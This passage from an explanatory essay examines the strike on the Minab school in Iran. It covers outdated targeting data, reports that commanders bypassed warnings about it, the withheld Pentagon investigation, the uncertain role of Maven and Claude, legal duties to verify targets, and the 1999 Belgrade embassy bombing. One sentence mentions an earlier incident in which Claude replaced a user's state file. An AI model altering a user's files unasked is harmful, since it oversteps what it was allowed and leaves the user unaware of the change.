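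In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little cause for doubt unless they compared new images with old ones. In July, however, CNN's sources said that the software used to develop targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed repeated warnings to verify it again. Analysts had been unable to update everything before the war began. Two of the sources said the commanders acted for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

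This is the most important claim about the case, and it rests on three anonymous sources who spoke to one news organisation. CENTCOM did not respond when The New Arab asked about it. The reported warnings were about the age of the intelligence, not about the building being a school.

### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon has apparently still not published its findings. It gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. CENTCOM then kept it. A US official told Cohen that the delay was for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

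On July 13, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month President Trump told Fox News it was possible that old intelligence or a mistake had led to the strike, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg story. The report had been nearly finished for months. By early December, there was no sign of its release.

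The secrecy may also have kept commanders from learning from the strike. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. They also said that military leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official disputed that this was significant, saying that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the review.

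### Whether AI played a part

The US military planned strikes on Iran with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit could best strike a target. Semafor reports that Maven cuts planning time from hours or days to minutes.

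Accounts differ on the role of the language model Claude in this work. According to The New York Times, Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, embedded in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account shows that Claude or Maven selected the school.

The New York Times reports that investigators examined whether AI was to blame. Semafor's sources blamed people instead, and Just Security notes that officials have called an AI error unlikely. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. CENTCOM declined to comment on AI's role, citing the investigation. Just Security suggests, only as a question for the investigators, that Maven may have passed on the DIA's old label and made it seem more reliable than it was.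 These reports do not establish whether any AI system handled the school's record, or whether one could have found the analyst's note.

### The duty to verify

The law of war already requires attackers to check that their information about a target is current. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Article 52 defines a military target by its contribution to military action "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building's past military use is not enough to make it a target.

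Article 57 also requires an attacker who has already decided to strike to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. This duty covers the gap between checking the target data and acting on it, and Just Security argues that it makes the second and third missiles at Minab a separate issue. Investigators would need to establish whether anyone assessed the result of the first missile before the others arrived, or whether all three were programmed in advance.

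The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Just Security explains that these provisions are still widely regarded as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. American military doctrine also requires officers to use current target data and review all sources of intelligence instead of simply accepting a database label. However, the US holds that an attack satisfies the law if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, so much depends on what the commanders knew. An honest belief based on a ten-year-old record is harder to call reasonable if the software had warned them about the record's age.

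Under Article 52, if it is unclear whether a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is serving a military purpose, the attacker must also presume that it isn't. But an officer who saw only the DIA's outdated label would have thought the school was a naval building and had no reason to apply the presumption. The rule would offer more protection if militaries treated a warning about old data as a reason for doubt in itself.

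Lawyers disagree about how serious the breach was. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* called the strike a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". In September, the UN mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission found a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

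Just Security concluded in March that the facts then known fell well short of a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. It thought commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' error without evidence that someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. CNN later reported a general warning about old data, which weakens that conclusion but does not overturn it because the warning was not specifically about this building. Dereliction of duty under US military law would be easier to prove, since negligence can be enough.

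### How much checking is feasible

A treaty on incendiary weapons that the United States has joined defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Lack of time therefore affects which precautions are feasible. On the first day of a war, a commander may fear that any delay will let the enemy disperse its forces or strike back, and there may be too few analysts to review every record.

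In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called the duty to verify targets "high but not absolute". It said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets, but has some discretion over how to use the available resources. It added that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if the precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases.

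These arguments are weaker for a building than for a moving target. The school had been on the same site for about a decade, and commercial satellite images showed what it was. Just Security finds using such old data hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. The US and Israel also chose when to start the war. They may have had good military reasons for the date, but a building would still have been there a day later. Commanders could have struck the targets they had verified and held back those flagged for old data.

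Checking also matters more when there are many targets. Suppose a military has a list of 1,000 buildings, all last verified ten years ago, and each building has the same small chance per year of being converted to civilian use. The formula for ageing records gives the expected number of mistakes on the list.

| Chance of conversion per year | Buildings now in civilian use | Chance that the list has at least one |
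|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 95 | Practically certain |

In the middle row, each record has a 99% chance of still being correct, but the list as a whole would almost certainly contain a school, a clinic or some other civilian building. If analysts had verified every building within the past month, the expected number of mistakes would fall from 10 to about 0.08.

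If comparing an old image with a new one takes fifteen minutes, checking the whole list takes 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 31 analysts. These figures are invented, and some buildings would take much longer because their use isn't visible from above. At Minab, the fence, the entrances and the sports field were visible, so an analyst would probably have had questions after even a quick comparison.

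### The Belgrade embassy

The United States had made a similar mistake before. On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

In July 1999 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that three things had gone wrong. The CIA had used an unsuitable method to work out the intended target's location from its street address. None of the military or intelligence databases used to validate targets listed the embassy's correct location. And nobody reviewing the target noticed either mistake.

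The embassy had moved in 1996, and American officials had visited it at its new address, but nobody had entered that address in the targeting databases. Tenet said a correct entry would have exposed the error. He also told the committee that database maintenance had suffered because the intelligence workforce had too much to do, and that it was impossible to keep databases current for cities around the world. The databases existed to catalogue targets, so diplomatic buildings received relatively little attention.

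At Minab, the outdated record was the reason for choosing the target. In Belgrade, a bad calculation produced the wrong target, and outdated records kept reviewers from catching the error. They looked for protected buildings near the coordinates, but the databases still listed the embassy at its old address in another part of the city. A check against stale data can therefore be worse than no check, because it gives people a reason to stop looking.

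In both cases, somebody had better information. Tenet described an intelligence officer who suspected the Belgrade building was not the arms agency and telephoned colleagues, but the doubt never reached anyone who stopped the attack. Investigators of the Minab strike were apparently examining another warning that had not reached the right people. Tenet was probably right that no agency can keep every record current, but an agency can verify the few thousand records it is about to act on.

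### Warnings that commanders could bypass

In most of the earlier cases, the agent did not realise that its information was out of date. The slow program at Amazon relied on an old check, and Alexey Grigorev did not know that Claude had replaced his state file. If CNN's sources are right, commanders approved the Minab strike even though they had been told that their intelligence was old.

The wording of the warnings may have been part of the problem. In the tests that recreated real AI incidents, agents mostly ignored notes that gave a fact without its consequence, and people may do the same. A warning like "This record is ten years old" doesn't tell the reader what could have changed. If hundreds of targets have the same warning, it also doesn't show which one is now a school. A new image beside the old one, or the analyst's note from 2019, would be harder to dismiss.

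A commander who stops to verify a target loses time immediately and will probably find that the record was correct. If the commander doesn't stop and the record is wrong, other people suffer most of the harm. Wording an alert better would not remove this pressure to hurry, and if anyone can dismiss the alert, the decision stays with the commander, who has the strongest reason to dismiss it.

The military could instead use software that automatically blocks a strike on a fixed target until an analyst has compared the target with a recent image. Commanders would probably insist on being able to override the block in an emergency. The software could then require a named officer outside the strike team to approve the override for each target separately, so that nobody could bypass the check for a whole list at once. It would also have to use the date of the image, not the date of the database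 entry, to decide whether the image is recent enough.
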